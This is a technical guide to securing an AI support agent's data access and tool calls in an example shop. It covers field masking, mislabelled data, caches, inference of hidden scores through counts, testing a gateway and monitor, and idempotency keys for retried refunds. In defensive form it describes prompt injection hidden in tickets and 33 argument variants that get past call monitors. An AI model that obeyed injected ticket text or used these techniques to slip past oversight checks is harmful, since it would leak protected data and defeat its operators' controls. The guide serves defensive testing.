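Ana is allowed to see order 4417, but the record may contain an internal fraud note that her agent does not need. A row filter can only return or withhold the whole record. Field removal returns the record without the note. Masking keeps the field but hides all or part of its value, for example by showing only the last four digits of a card number. Pattern masking searches free text for strings that look like passwords or card numbers and blanks them out.

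Millstone and colleagues added these filters one at a time to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping the prompt and tasks the same. A protected trial has no leak and no forbidden change.

| Filters in place | What the added step handles | Trials protected | Task fulfilled | Allowed work fulfilled without a leak or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record controls | Forbidden calls and records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
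| + field removal | Protected notes inside permitted records | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| + masking and write guard | Email addresses in a directory, and protected fields in updates | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| + pattern masking | Credentials in text that stays visible | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

Record controls alone left more than half of the trials unprotected, because the secret was often inside a record the agent was allowed to read. The size of each gain depends on where the researchers placed protected data. The third step combines masking with a write guard, which removes forbidden fields from the agent's updates, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

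The 100 percent figure applies only to these tasks. Pattern masking will miss some secrets, such as a card number that a customer has written out in words. The shop should remove any field that the agent does not need and keep pattern masking for text that the agent has to read, such as the ticket itself.

Millstone and colleagues filter records before they remove fields. If the shop removed the region field first, the record filter could no longer identify which tickets came from the EU.

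Checking only the wording of the final answer protects much less. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. It eliminated long copied passages, but an attacker who adapted three successive questions still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, compared with 3.3 percent after one question. The model had the source text and could express the facts in other words.

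### Labels that are missing or out of date

A region filter works only if each chunk is labelled with the right region, so when software splits a long ticket into chunks, every chunk has to inherit the ticket's label. If an import job drops some labels, a filter in application code that removes everything marked "US" will let the unlabelled chunks through. A filter that returns only chunks marked "EU" will hide them, which is the safer error.

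Liu and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels. With clean labels, filtering before the search blocked the forbidden documents. When 12.5 percent of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as public, the models copied protected passages word for word in 9.4 to 12.5 percent of cases. Denying access to unlabelled documents by default solves this problem, but it doesn't catch a US ticket wrongly marked "EU". Finding wrong labels requires comparing a sample of labels with the original records.

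Correct labels can also become outdated. If the shop transfers a ticket from the EU team to the US team, the search index keeps the old region until something updates it. In Budigi and Sirigiri's simulation, the metadata and the vector were mismatched for an average of 3.54 milliseconds. With a nightly update, the mismatch could last a day. Writing the metadata and the vector in one transaction prevents the mismatch.

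Ana's own rights change as well. If each chunk lists the employees who may read it, removing Ana from the EU team means updating every EU chunk, and she keeps access to any that the update misses. If the chunk stores only its region and the database looks up Ana's regions for each query, one change to staff_regions is enough.

Deletion can also be incomplete, because some vector indexes only mark an entry as deleted. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chakraborttii and colleagues in which the vectors stayed in the index until someone rebuilt it, and an attacker with access to the vectors could partly reconstruct the text. Ana's search would not return an entry marked as deleted, but someone with a stolen copy of the index could recover some of its text.

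### Caches, memory and service accounts

A permission filter that works on the first request can fail when software caches the result and reuses it. Suppose a colleague with access to US tickets asks about late deliveries, and the harness caches the answer under the text of the question. When Ana asks the same question, she receives the colleague's answer without a new search. The cache key needs to include the user or the exact set of rights, and a change in those rights has to invalidate the entry.

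Arceo and Narsing note that text from earlier turns stays in an agent's context without a new permission check. If Ana loses access to a ticket at noon, a conversation from the morning may still contain it. The harness should start a new conversation when a user's rights change, because a filter on new searches cannot remove the old text.

Shared memory adds more routes to the same data. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) examines MemClaw, a production memory service that several of its authors helped to build. MemClaw's rules limited some memories to one agent or group within a customer's account. But when an agent requested a memory by its identifier, the service checked only the customer, even though it had already established which agent was calling. An agent that had the identifier could therefore fetch another group's memory.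 The operator fixed the gap during the study. To catch such gaps, a test has to request the same record through every available route.

Service accounts can also bypass filters. A query from the shop's account runs with that account's rights, and row-level security may not restrict it, because PostgreSQL by default exempts the table's owner and administrators from its policies. If a developer creates the table and runs the agent's queries from the same account, the queries will return every row, and no error will show that the policy is inactive. The gateway should use an account that neither owns the table nor has the right to bypass its policies.

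### What a count reveals

A hidden field can leak even if its value never appears in a response. Suppose the shop removes the fraud score, a whole number from 0 to 100, from every order, but a search tool still accepts conditions on it and returns the number of matches. The agent can then find the score of order 4417 by asking whether it is above or below a series of values:

| Condition on order 4417 | Matches | Possible scores |
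|---|---|---|
| score ≥ 50 | 1 | 50 to 100 |
| score ≥ 75 | 0 | 50 to 74 |
| score ≥ 62 | 1 | 62 to 74 |
| score ≥ 68 | 1 | 68 to 74 |
| score ≥ 71 | 0 | 68 to 70 |
| score ≥ 69 | 0 | 68 |

Each answer roughly halves the range, so seven queries are enough for any score. All six responses here passed the field filter because none contained the field.

In Millstone and colleagues' experiment, an agent searched on a masked email field and reported two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". The automatic check for protected values found no failure because no address had appeared. One of the two models that judged the answers classed this one as a disclosure of protected facts, and the other classed it as revealing only that such data existed.

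Suppressing small counts does not fully close this gap. Suppose the tool refuses to report counts below five. If a search finds nine orders from March with a score of at least 50, and the same search without order 4417 finds eight, then order 4417 scored at least 50. Researchers who study statistical databases have long known about this problem. Millstone and colleagues suggest minimum group sizes, rounded counts and limits on related queries as possible defences, but did not test them.

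For the shop, the simplest measure is to let the agent search and sort only by fields it may read. The policy's own conditions can still use hidden fields, because the agent cannot vary them. The tool should also count results after filtering, because Ana's agent could infer from "Showing 8 of 12 tickets" that four hidden tickets match.

### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2026, a filter of this kind failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to keep Copilot from processing them. Microsoft told customers in a notice quoted by Windows Central that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails even where such a policy was in place. Microsoft blamed a code issue that let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft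 admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Inboxes were unaffected.

In a statement printed in The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft later said that the users had written the emails themselves. In the same statement, as quoted by DIGIT, Microsoft said that access controls "remained intact" and that it had sent a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide. On this account, nobody gained access to another person's mail. The filter that failed was the one that limits the assistant to processing only part of what the user may read.

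The same distinction applies in Ana's shop if she can open an internal fraud note herself but her agent should never receive it. A test that checks only whether the agent shows Ana something she has no right to see would not detect the agent receiving the note. The Copilot exclusion worked for one folder and failed for two others, so the shop also needs to check that its rule covers every place where a copy of the note could be, including drafts, attachments and exports.

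## Testing permission filters and call policies

The Copilot filter failed only in Sent Items and Drafts, so a tester who tried only the inbox would have found nothing wrong. To look for such gaps, the shop can first use a test program to send tool calls directly to the gateway, without a model, and then test the whole agent. The direct tests can cover far more cases, and their results do not depend on which calls a model proposes.

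### Why the first tests leave the model out

Suppose a tester hides text in a ticket telling the agent to refund 400 euros, runs the agent and finds that the payment service paid nothing. The gateway may have blocked the refund. But the model may also have ignored the instruction, in which case the result would have been the same with the gateway's check switched off.

In the experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues, the larger model proposed none of the attacker's calls when spotlighting and a detector were in place. No attack could then succeed with or without the monitor, so those runs cannot show whether the monitor works. The runs with the monitor alone do test it, because the model still proposed most of the attacker's calls.

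A direct test avoids the problem by sending the forbidden call itself:

1. Set up a test copy of the shop, with a payment service and a mail server that record requests but move no money and send no mail.
2. Sign in as a test user, so that the token goes through the same identity checks as in production.
3. Send the tool call to the gateway in the form the harness would use.
4. Compare the reply, the data in it and the requests that reached the backend with the expected result.
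5. Reset the data before the next call.

The fourth step has to include the backend because a gateway with a bug could return an error after the payment service has already paid. Each test takes a fraction of a second, costs nothing in model fees, and can send calls that a model would rarely propose, such as a refund of minus 30 euros. Lost and delayed responses need separate tests with injected faults.

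### The test matrix

A test matrix lists the caller, the record, the system state and the expected result for each call. The matrix below adds Ben, a colleague who may see only US tickets. Order 4417 is from the EU and order 5120 is from the US.

| Caller | Call | Record or state | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | search_tickets, "late delivery" | 5 EU and 20 US tickets match | The 5 EU tickets |
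| Ben | The same search | The same tickets | The 20 US tickets |
| Ana | The same search | Another matching ticket has no region | The 5 EU tickets only |
| Ana | read_order | Order 4417 | The order without its fraud note |
| Ana | read_order | Order 5120 | The same reply as for an order that does not exist |
| Ana | issue_refund, 30 or 50 euros | Order 4417 | Runs |
| Ana | issue_refund, 51 or 100 euros | Order 4417 | Waits for confirmation |
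| Ana | issue_refund, 101 or −30 euros | Order 4417 | Refused |
| Ana | issue_refund, 30 euros | Fraud status missing | Refused |
| Ana | issue_refund, 30 euros | Ana has just left the EU team | Refused |
| Ana | issue_refund, 30 euros | Decision point down | Refused with an outage error |
| Ana | issue_refund, 30 euros | Decision point running again | Runs |
| Ana | send_email | Customer on the open ticket | Sent |
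| Ana | send_email | The same customer and a second address | Refused |

These rows are a sample. Two callers, four tools and five states (allowed, forbidden, revoked, unlabelled and decision point down) give 40 combinations, before any variation in amounts. The amounts are on either side of each limit because a common coding mistake is to write "less than" for "at most". The row on Ana's departure also needs a time limit. If her token stays valid for five minutes, the shop has to decide whether a refund in the fourth minute counts as a failure.

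Nearly every test case that expects a refusal has a similar case that must succeed. Without the second kind, a gateway that refused everything would pass, and a search that returned nothing would pass every leak test. Arceo and Narsing therefore ran 300 authorised queries in each configuration, alongside the 300 queries for another tenant's documents. Their access rules also gave the correct result in all 48 cases of a separate matrix.

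The expected results in the last column of the matrix must come from the written rules, not from the policy code, and the resource owners should fill them in. If a program generated them from a coded rule with a mistyped limit, they would contain the same mistake and the test would pass.

Two people should do this separately, because rules are often less clear than they seem. In the benchmark by Jing and colleagues, three security specialists independently labelled 200 contexts as permitted or forbidden, and all three agreed on 186. Discussing the other 14 reversed the majority's label in three. Two contexts could still be read more strictly, depending on who had to issue an approval. In the shop, if two owners disagree on a cell, the rule behind it needs rewriting before anyone tests it.

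A permission filter or call policy can fail by allowing calls that a task doesn't require or by blocking calls that it does. Tests need a separate score for each failure, because a single score can hide either one. *Ajar* (2026) measures how much privilege a defence leaves open by sorting the calls in an existing benchmark into required and excess calls for each task. Over-privilege leakage is the share of excess calls that the defence allows, weighted by harm, and sufficiency is the share of required calls that it allows.

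Its developers applied the method to five defences on AgentDojo. Two of them differed by less than 0.009 in leakage but by 37 percentage points in the share of harmless tasks they let the agent complete. One of the tightest defences also refused the most calls that its tasks were allowed to make. Leakage also varied between runs on identical input, which would be a fault to investigate in a filter written in ordinary code.

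### Planted marker records

A marker record is a made-up record containing a string that occurs nowhere else. The shop could put "heron-5521" in a made-up US ticket about a late courier, run Ana's searches and look for that string in everything the gateway returns. If it appears, a US ticket has leaked, and nobody has to judge whether the text looks confidential to know that.

Margalit and colleagues used markers to test MemClaw, the shared memory service, in production. They set up four groups of six agents, and one agent in each group stored two secrets, one for the group and one for itself. Every agent then searched for every secret, using the secret's own text as the query so that a poor match would not hide a leak. Of these 192 probes, 28 should have found the secret and 164 should not. Although the search was filtered by group, it returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden probes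 and failed to return it in 4 of the 28 permitted ones.

The researchers also tested fetching a memory by its identifier, the route on which the service had failed to check the agent's group. After the operator fixed this, agents without the right to read across groups received none of the 36 memories they requested, and agents with the right received all 36. The second result shows that the fix had not stopped the leak by breaking the route for everyone.

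The shop should give each copy of a record its own marker, with one string in the ticket, another in its attachment and a third in the nightly export. If a marker turns up where it shouldn't, testers can tell which route leaked. Testers of the Copilot filter could have found the fault by planting one labelled email in each mail folder.

The tester should run the same searches once on the test copy with the filter switched off, to confirm that the marker appears when nothing blocks it. Arceo and Narsing's unfiltered runs served this purpose, since nearly all the forbidden queries leaked there. The tester should also look for the marker in the gateway's response to the harness rather than in the agent's final answer, because the model may have paraphrased the ticket and dropped the string.

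### Two users who differ in one right

A paired-user test can find authorisation errors even when nobody knows the complete correct answer to a query, which is often the case. The tester creates two users who are identical except that one has an additional right, sends the same call as each of them and compares the results. Removing a right must never give access to anything new, so there is an error if a user with only EU rights can open an order that a user with both EU and US rights cannot.

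If a search returns only the ten best matches, the user without rights to US tickets may receive EU tickets that ranked eleventh or lower for the other user. Both users are entitled to these tickets, so the tester should compare complete result sets, or check that the user with more rights can open every ticket the other user received.

Rules that take access away need different treatment. One of the sample policies in *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) forbids interns to create task lists, so removing a person from the interns group correctly adds a permission. Quotas cause a similar complication. In the deletion example by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, widening one permission blocked a sequence of calls that had worked before, so narrowing it again makes that sequence possible. Paired tests of a policy with quotas should therefore compare single calls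 that start from the same unused quotas.

### A second implementation and random inputs

People who write test cases by hand tend to test the situations they have already thought of. Differential testing generates random inputs and runs each one through two independent implementations of the same rules. Whenever the results differ, at least one implementation is wrong, and the test reports the disagreement.

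Amazon's developers test the policy language Cedar by comparing two versions of it. One is a 1,673-line model in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The other is the production version in Rust, where the corresponding code has 15,693 lines. Every day a program generates millions of policies, records and requests and compares the two versions' outputs. Disselkoen and colleagues report that these comparisons had found ten bugs by 2024, six in the part that makes authorisation decisions and four in the validator, which checks policies for errors before use. One comparison exposed a fault in an outside software package that read IP addresses, and the team replaced the package with its own code.

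Purely random inputs would have found fewer bugs, because a policy generated separately from a record usually refers to fields that the record does not have, and the test then exercises little besides the error handling. The Cedar team first generates a description of the data types, then records that fit it, and then policies and requests that use those records. The team also keeps a looser generator to test the error handling, which well-formed inputs would never reach.

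The shop can use the method on its own rules and does not need to test Cedar again. A colleague who has not seen the Cedar policy writes the refund rule from the handbook in some 20 lines of Python. A program then generates orders with different regions, ages and fraud statuses, leaving some of these values out, and with amounts clustered around 0, 50 and 100 euros. Each disagreement between the two versions is a bug in one of them or an ambiguity in the handbook. The method cannot find a mistake that both versions share, for example if both authors applied "at most 100 euros" to each refund when finance meant the whole order.

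Property-based testing also generates random inputs but needs only one implementation. The tester states a rule that must hold for every input, and the testing tool searches for an input that breaks it. For Cedar, one such rule is that printing a policy as text and reading it back must give the same policy. A policy that changes when software saves and reloads it could grant rights that nobody wrote into it. Tests of this rule found six bugs. Tests of all the rules together found 11, in addition to the ten found by comparing the two versions.

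For Ana's ticket search, a useful property is:

```
filtered(query) = EU tickets ∩ unfiltered(query)
```

For any query the agent writes, the filtered search must return exactly the EU tickets that the unfiltered search returns. The test fails if a US ticket leaks into the results or an EU ticket is missing. A query generator that combines conditions with OR will soon produce the query with the missing brackets from the previous section.

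### Breaking the filter on purpose

A test suite that always passes may be testing very little. Mutation testing measures this by introducing small faults into the filter. A program deletes the region condition, changes "at most" to "less than", or removes the check when a client requests an order by its number. After each change, it runs all the tests. If they all still pass, they would miss the same fault in the real filter.

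Millstone and colleagues checked their boundary with a conformance suite before running any agents. The suite covers 25 obligations, such as ensuring that the agent's rules never loosen the owner's, in 352 combinations of conditions. People wrote the expected requests and responses by hand. Property-based tests checked that the order of the rules makes no difference and that adding a restriction never widens access.

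The researchers then broke individual stages of the boundary. The suite caught every mutation that changed the boundary's behaviour, including 20 in individual stages and three in the full pipeline. Two further mutations made no difference in any of the 352 combinations. They may be harmless everywhere, or they may matter only in situations the suite does not include.

Even this suite did not detect the query defect that affected 116 trials of the main experiment. When the simulated backend could not process a query with an added filter, it fell back to a different one. This broadened filters and also removed the sort order from 51 queries, which can change which records appear when results are limited. The suite did not cover the fallback path, and all the mutations were in code that it did cover, so a perfect mutation score was not evidence that untested paths worked correctly. A property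 test like the one for Ana's search, run against the real database with randomly combined conditions, would have had a good chance of finding the defect.

One reason to include calls that must succeed is that a change to the policy can block legitimate work. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 systematic changes to policies and checked whether each one let a forbidden run through or made the legitimate task impossible.

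| Effect of the change | Policies |
|---|---|
| Permitted something forbidden | 5 |
| Blocked the legitimate task | 22 |
| Both | 2 |
| Neither | 31 |
| Policy could not be read | 7 |

Of the 29 harmful changes, 22 only blocked legitimate work, so a test suite that checked only for leaks would have missed them.

### Thirty-three ways past an argument check

Many policies depend on the arguments of a call, and one argument can take many forms. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 attack variants, each of which would cause an unauthorised effect if it ran, and tested four versions of their monitor on them.

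| Check | Variants admitted, of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Naive argument checks | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 |
| Rights bound to the task, with a rule on confidential data | 1 |

The list of tools fails because the attacks mostly use tools that the task needs. The argument checks have a few general kinds of error. Some are written for a single value but receive a list, so they check only the first recipient of an email. Some compare only part of a name, so an outside domain passes because it ends in the same letters as the company's own. Others interpret text differently from the program that acts on it, for example in web addresses, file paths, capital letters in argument names and numbers sent as text. A check may also approve a command without detecting a second one attached to it.

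The gateway can prevent most of these errors by converting each argument to one standard form, comparing the whole value with the permitted one and forwarding the value it checked. For send_email, it would split the recipient field into separate addresses and require exactly one, equal to the address on the open ticket.

Binding rights to the task works even better than hardening a check, because the rule only has to recognise the few good values rather than every bad one.

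Ordinary attack tests would not have revealed the difference between the naive and the hardened checks. In the runs with real models, whose attacks did not vary the arguments, attacks on the smaller model succeeded 10 percent of the time with the naive checks and 9 percent with the hardened ones. For the larger model, the rates were 21 and 22 percent. A simulated attacker then made up to 25 attempts per campaign, trying three variants of the arguments in each and remembering which had failed. It got past the naive checks in 85 percent of campaigns and the hardened ones in 31 percent. The model's obedience was simulated, but the monitors and the argument variants were real code.

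### What zero leaks in 300 probes means

Arceo and Narsing found no leaks in 300 probes of their filtered search. The leak rate could still be above zero. If a fraction p of all such requests leaks and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95 percent confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
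```

| Independent probes without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 300 clean probes, the shop can rule out leak rates above about 1 percent. At a thousand searches a day, there could still be up to ten leaks daily. The 90 injection probes in the same study rule out only rates above 3.3 percent. Published figures can differ slightly with the method. For zero leaks in 80 probes, Margalit and colleagues report an upper limit of 4.6 percent because they use a two-sided interval, while the formula above gives 3.7 percent.

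The formula assumes that each probe is drawn independently from the requests the shop cares about, and paraphrases of one request violate that assumption. If the filter handles "late parcels" correctly, it will almost certainly handle "delayed deliveries" correctly too, because the same code compares the same region labels. Sending the same request to a deterministic filter a thousand times reveals no more than sending it once.

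Millstone and colleagues allow for this by counting two paraphrases run three times each as one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with rules in the prompt and the full boundary, had no recorded failures on 71 tasks run three times each. Treating these as 213 independent trials would give a bound of 1.4 percent, but counting each of the 35 groups of similar scenarios as one trial raises it to 8.2 percent. Arceo and Narsing's 90 injection probes come from four categories of attack. If all the probes in a category had the same outcome, the 90 probes would amount to four trials, with a bound of 53 percent. The right bound is probably somewhere between that and the 3.3 percent for 90 independent trials, and the published counts are not enough to narrow the range.

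A bound also applies only to the kind of request the testers sampled. MemClaw's search returned no forbidden facts in 80 probes in one experiment, but 72 forbidden secrets in 164 probes in another. Both experiments were part of the same study and tested the same service, but they used different records and queries.

The assumption fails for attackers, because they do not choose requests at random. Suppose one request in 10,000 leaks because of an unusual combination of conditions. Three thousand random probes would probably miss it, but an attacker who finds the combination can use it every time. For example, by varying the arguments, the simulated attacker got past a check that had looked adequate against fixed attacks. The shop can use the bound to estimate accidental leaks in ordinary traffic. For attacks, it should run its own search and report how long it searched, which methods it used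 and what it found, without converting the result to a percentage.

The matrix needs no bound because its cells are a list of conditions that the shop chose. The useful figure is how many of those conditions the shop tested. Any leak is a bug to fix, and the request that caused it becomes a permanent test.

### Analysing the policy without running it

Static analysis can cover every possible request, not just the ones that tests try. A tool translates the Cedar policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them. To compare an old policy with a rewritten one, the solver looks for a request that one allows and the other denies. If it proves that none exists, the two policies are equivalent. According to *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, the designers kept Cedar simple enough for this translation to be exact.

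If the shop splits Ana's refund rule into two shorter ones, it can prove that the split changed no permissions. It can also compare the real policy with a version that adds a ban on refunds above 100 euros. If the two are equivalent, the real policy never permits a larger refund. Hand-written tests could not establish this for every order and employee.

A simpler tool, Cedar's validator, checks policies against a description of the data types. It would catch a rule that refers to "resource.fraud_reveiw", a field that does not exist. Without this check, Cedar would always skip a ban that contained such a misspelling.

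Neither tool can check whether a limit is the one finance meant. The results also hold only if the description of the data types matches what the gateway sends, and the formulas leave out much of the enforcement. Millstone and colleagues point out that two policies can agree on every permit and denial and still return different fields to the agent, because annotations control the fields and the analysis does not read them. They could not run the analysis on their own release because they had described its data in another format. The analysis also cannot show that a pattern mask finds every card number, or what an agent might infer from the records it does receive.

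Agenra, a policy language by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, includes an analyser that checks sequences of calls up to a chosen length. In one example, an agent has to remove the private fields from a report, look up a recipient's address, get approval and send the report once. The analyser found no forbidden email in any sequence of up to five events, but it labelled this result "vacuous" instead of safe because a successful delivery takes six events. At six events, it found deliveries and still no violation. When the researchers raised the sending limit to two, it found a sequence with a second email, and they reproduced it on the real tools.

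The work this kind of search requires grows quickly with the number of events. A search with six events took 66,575 steps and less than a second, while one with eight took 12.3 million steps and more than two and a half minutes. The result also depends on the analyser's model of the tools. If a real tool can return something that the model omits, the proof does not cover that case.

### Testing the whole agent

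The second stage tests the complete system because direct tests of the gateway cannot find faults outside it, such as a cache in the harness that gives Ana a colleague's answer, or a route from the agent to the payment service that bypasses the gateway. At first, a script replaces the model. It proposes any call the tester chooses, including forbidden calls in many forms, so no test depends on fooling a model.

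A script is also a harder test than a real model, so it can reveal more of the gaps in a monitor. In the runs with real models, at most 8 percent of attacks got past the task-bound monitor. Aljumaily and colleagues also used a script to simulate a fully compromised model, which obeyed every injected instruction and tried every variant. An attack got past the same monitor in 23 percent of those runs. All of these successful attacks involved less serious actions, such as a false report or a phishing link in a permitted email.

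The tester then puts the real model back and records, for each run, whether the model proposed the forbidden call, whether the call reached the gateway and whether it took effect. Runs without a proposal count as evidence of the model's resistance, and the tester excludes them when judging the gateway. The tests also show whether the agent stops after a denial or retries the refund with smaller amounts.

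Software usually does the scoring, and it needs checking too. In the study by Aljumaily and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled 200 runs by hand to test their automatic rule for whether the model had proposed the attacker's call. In the first check, they found that the rule counted reading a secret file as obeying an instruction to email it, so they corrected the rule. Each researcher then agreed with the corrected rule on at least 96 percent of the runs. Most remaining disagreements were about paraphrased or malformed attempts, which the rule tended to miss.

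The direct tests are quick enough to run after every change to the policy, the gateway, a tool's schema or the search index. When only the model changes, the shop needs to rerun only the tests of the whole agent, because the gateway's decisions do not depend on the model. The shop can also keep a few marker tickets in production permanently and raise an alarm if a string from one of them appears in a response to someone who is not allowed to see that ticket.

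## Making repeated writes harmless with idempotency keys

The refund of 30 euros for the cracked mug can pass every permission test and still be paid twice, giving the customer 60 euros. Suppose the harness sends the refund request and times out after 30 seconds without a reply. The payment service may never have received the request, it may have paid before the network lost its reply, or it may still have the request in a queue and pay a minute later, which is called a late commit. The customer may be paid twice if the harness sends the request again, or get nothing if it gives up.

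*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of duplicate side effects in agents, calls these three outcomes observation-equivalent. The harness gets the same timeout in each case. If it then queries whether the write took effect (a read-back), it also gets the same answer in each case until a payment becomes visible.

The Model Context Protocol does not resolve the uncertainty. Under the July 2026 revision, a broken response stream loses the request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to send it again with a new request ID, so the server can't use that ID to recognise a repeat. Closing the stream counts as cancellation, but the Model Context Protocol transport rules only require the server to try to stop "as soon as practical", and the server may have made the payment by then.

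### Writes that are already safe to repeat

An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, because a second request leaves the ticket closed. Adding a comment, sending an email and refunding 30 euros are not.

Sometimes a different tool design is enough to make repeated requests harmless. "Refund 30 euros on order 4417" issues another refund each time it runs, but "raise the total refunded on order 4417 to 30 euros" issues only one. If a second mug turns out to be cracked, the next request raises the total to 60. But if two employees each handle one of the mugs, both may request a total of 30, leaving the customer 30 euros short.

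Even a naturally idempotent write can cause trouble if it arrives late. Suppose a request to close a ticket times out, a retry closes the ticket, and a colleague then reopens it. When the original request arrives, it closes the ticket again. If closing a ticket also emails the customer, each repeat may send another email. Munjal, in slides for a developer conference, lists emails, audit entries and usage meters among the things a repeat must leave unchanged.

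### What the service does with a key

For other writes, the client sends an idempotency key with the request. After checking that the caller may make the refund, the payment service does the following:

1. It looks up the key together with the tenant, the account that sent it. Two tenants can then use the same key without receiving each other's results.
2. If it finds the key, it compares a fingerprint, such as a checksum of the order number and amount, with the one it stored. If they differ, it refuses the request.
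3. If the fingerprints match and a result is stored, it returns that result and does nothing else.
4. If they match but there is no result yet, the first request is still running, and the service reports a conflict.
5. If the key is new, it reserves the key, makes the refund and stores the result.

The reservation has to be a single step that only one request can win. If the service first looks for the key and then inserts it, two copies of a request that arrive together may both find nothing and both pay. A database prevents this with a uniqueness constraint on the tenant and key. In PostgreSQL, the fifth step could look like this:

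```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO requests (tenant, key, fingerprint)
VALUES ('shop', '8c1f0a52', 'order=4417;eur=30');

INSERT INTO refunds (order_id, amount_eur)
VALUES ('4417', 30);

UPDATE requests SET result = 'refund 901 made'
WHERE tenant = 'shop' AND key = '8c1f0a52';
COMMIT;
```

If a second copy of the request arrives while this transaction is running, its first INSERT waits. If the transaction commits, that INSERT fails, and the service reads the stored result and returns it. If the transaction fails and the database rolls it back, the INSERT succeeds and the service makes the refund for the second copy. To report a conflict immediately instead, the service can limit how long the INSERT waits.

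The key and the refund have to be in the same transaction because the service can crash at any point:

| How the service commits | State after a crash in between | What a retry does |
|---|---|---|
| Refund first, then key | Refund without a key | Pays again |
| Key first, then refund | Key without a refund | Finds the key and never pays |
| Both in one transaction | Both or neither | Returns the result or pays for the first time |

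A transaction covers only its own database, so this isn't enough if a bank makes the payment. The usual solution is an outbox, a table of messages waiting to go out. The service writes the key and an instruction to the bank in one transaction, and a separate worker sends the instruction and then marks it as done. If the worker crashes between those two steps, it sends the instruction again. The worker should therefore send the bank a key too, stored with the instruction so that every retry uses the same one. If the bank ignores keys, the outbox still guarantees that the instruction goes out, but the bank may pay twice.

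### Stripe's rules

Services differ in how long they keep a key and what they return for a failed request. The payment company Stripe has two sets of rules, one for its v1 interface, which still includes most of Stripe's functions, and one for the newer v2. The table combines Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and *API v2 overview*.

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in which a repeat counts as a repeat | 24 hours | 30 days |
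| First request succeeded | Returns the saved response | Changes nothing and returns an updated response |
| First request failed after it began to run | Returns the saved error | Tries the failed work again and returns the new response |
| Same key with different arguments | Returns an error | (no rule stated) |

The saved errors in v1 include status 500, a general server error, so a harness that retries will keep getting the same 500, even if the payment went through. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown and not to try a new key until they know what happened. They can look up the refund or wait for a webhook, a message that Stripe sends when something changes in the account. The shop should put its own reference number in the refund's metadata so it can match any refund it later finds to the request that timed out.

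v1 does not save errors that occur before the work starts, such as an invalid argument or too many requests in a short time, so the harness can use the same key once it has dealt with the cause. On a conflict, it should wait and try again with the same key, since a new one could start a second refund.

Expiry matters most after a long outage. If a refund times out on Friday evening and the harness resumes on Monday, Stripe's v1 API may already have deleted the key, so retrying with it could start a new refund. Stripe advises clients to stop retrying after 24 hours, whether with the old key or a new one, and to look up the outcome instead.

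The store of keys can also fail. Adyen, another payment company, then returns status 503 and lets clients either retry later or send the request without a key. The shop should wait, because without a key, retrying a refund after a lost reply could issue it twice.

### The IETF draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has been working on a common format for idempotency keys. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) defines a header for the key and three errors: 400 for a missing key, 409 if the first request is still running, and 422 for a key reused with different request contents. It also recommends combining the client's key with attributes known only to the server. Otherwise, an attacker who guesses a simple key could retrieve another client's stored response.

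The text is still a draft. The current version dates from 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027. Many services already have something similar under another name. For example, PayPal uses a header called PayPal-Request-Id, and Square recommends a field in the request body.

What a service should return for a repeated request is still open in the draft. In the earlier version, Jena and Dalal (2025) wanted the service to return the original result, whether success or error, as Stripe's v1 does. The 2026 version calls for a response "consistent with the request being completed according to the user's intent", which seems closer to Stripe's v2, but this wording is marked as open for discussion. Until it is settled, the shop has to read each service's documentation and test what happens after an error.

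### Who makes the key

The harness should make the key, once for each intended action, before the first attempt. When the policy has permitted Ana's refund, the harness writes a record like this to its own database and only then sends the request:

```
{ "key": "8c1f0a52",
  "employee": "ana", "ticket": "T-2291",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "4417", "amount_eur": 30 },
  "state": "sent" }
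```

(A real key would be longer. Stripe and the IETF draft both recommend a random identifier such as a UUID.) After a timeout, the harness changes the state to "unknown" and resends the stored request with the stored key. If the harness crashes, it finds the record when it restarts and continues with the same key.

A key made later or elsewhere is less reliable. The model should not make the key, because after a timeout it writes a new tool call instead of replaying the old one. *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that the model may reword an argument, round a number or add a field, any of which would change a key computed from the request. In Li's experiments, an agent sometimes made a new key for the retry by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

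Models can also choose the wrong key. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave models the valid key for an operation that had timed out and, in some runs, a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one a "candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. *RetryBench* tested only four tasks. The harness can avoid the problem by never showing keys to the model.

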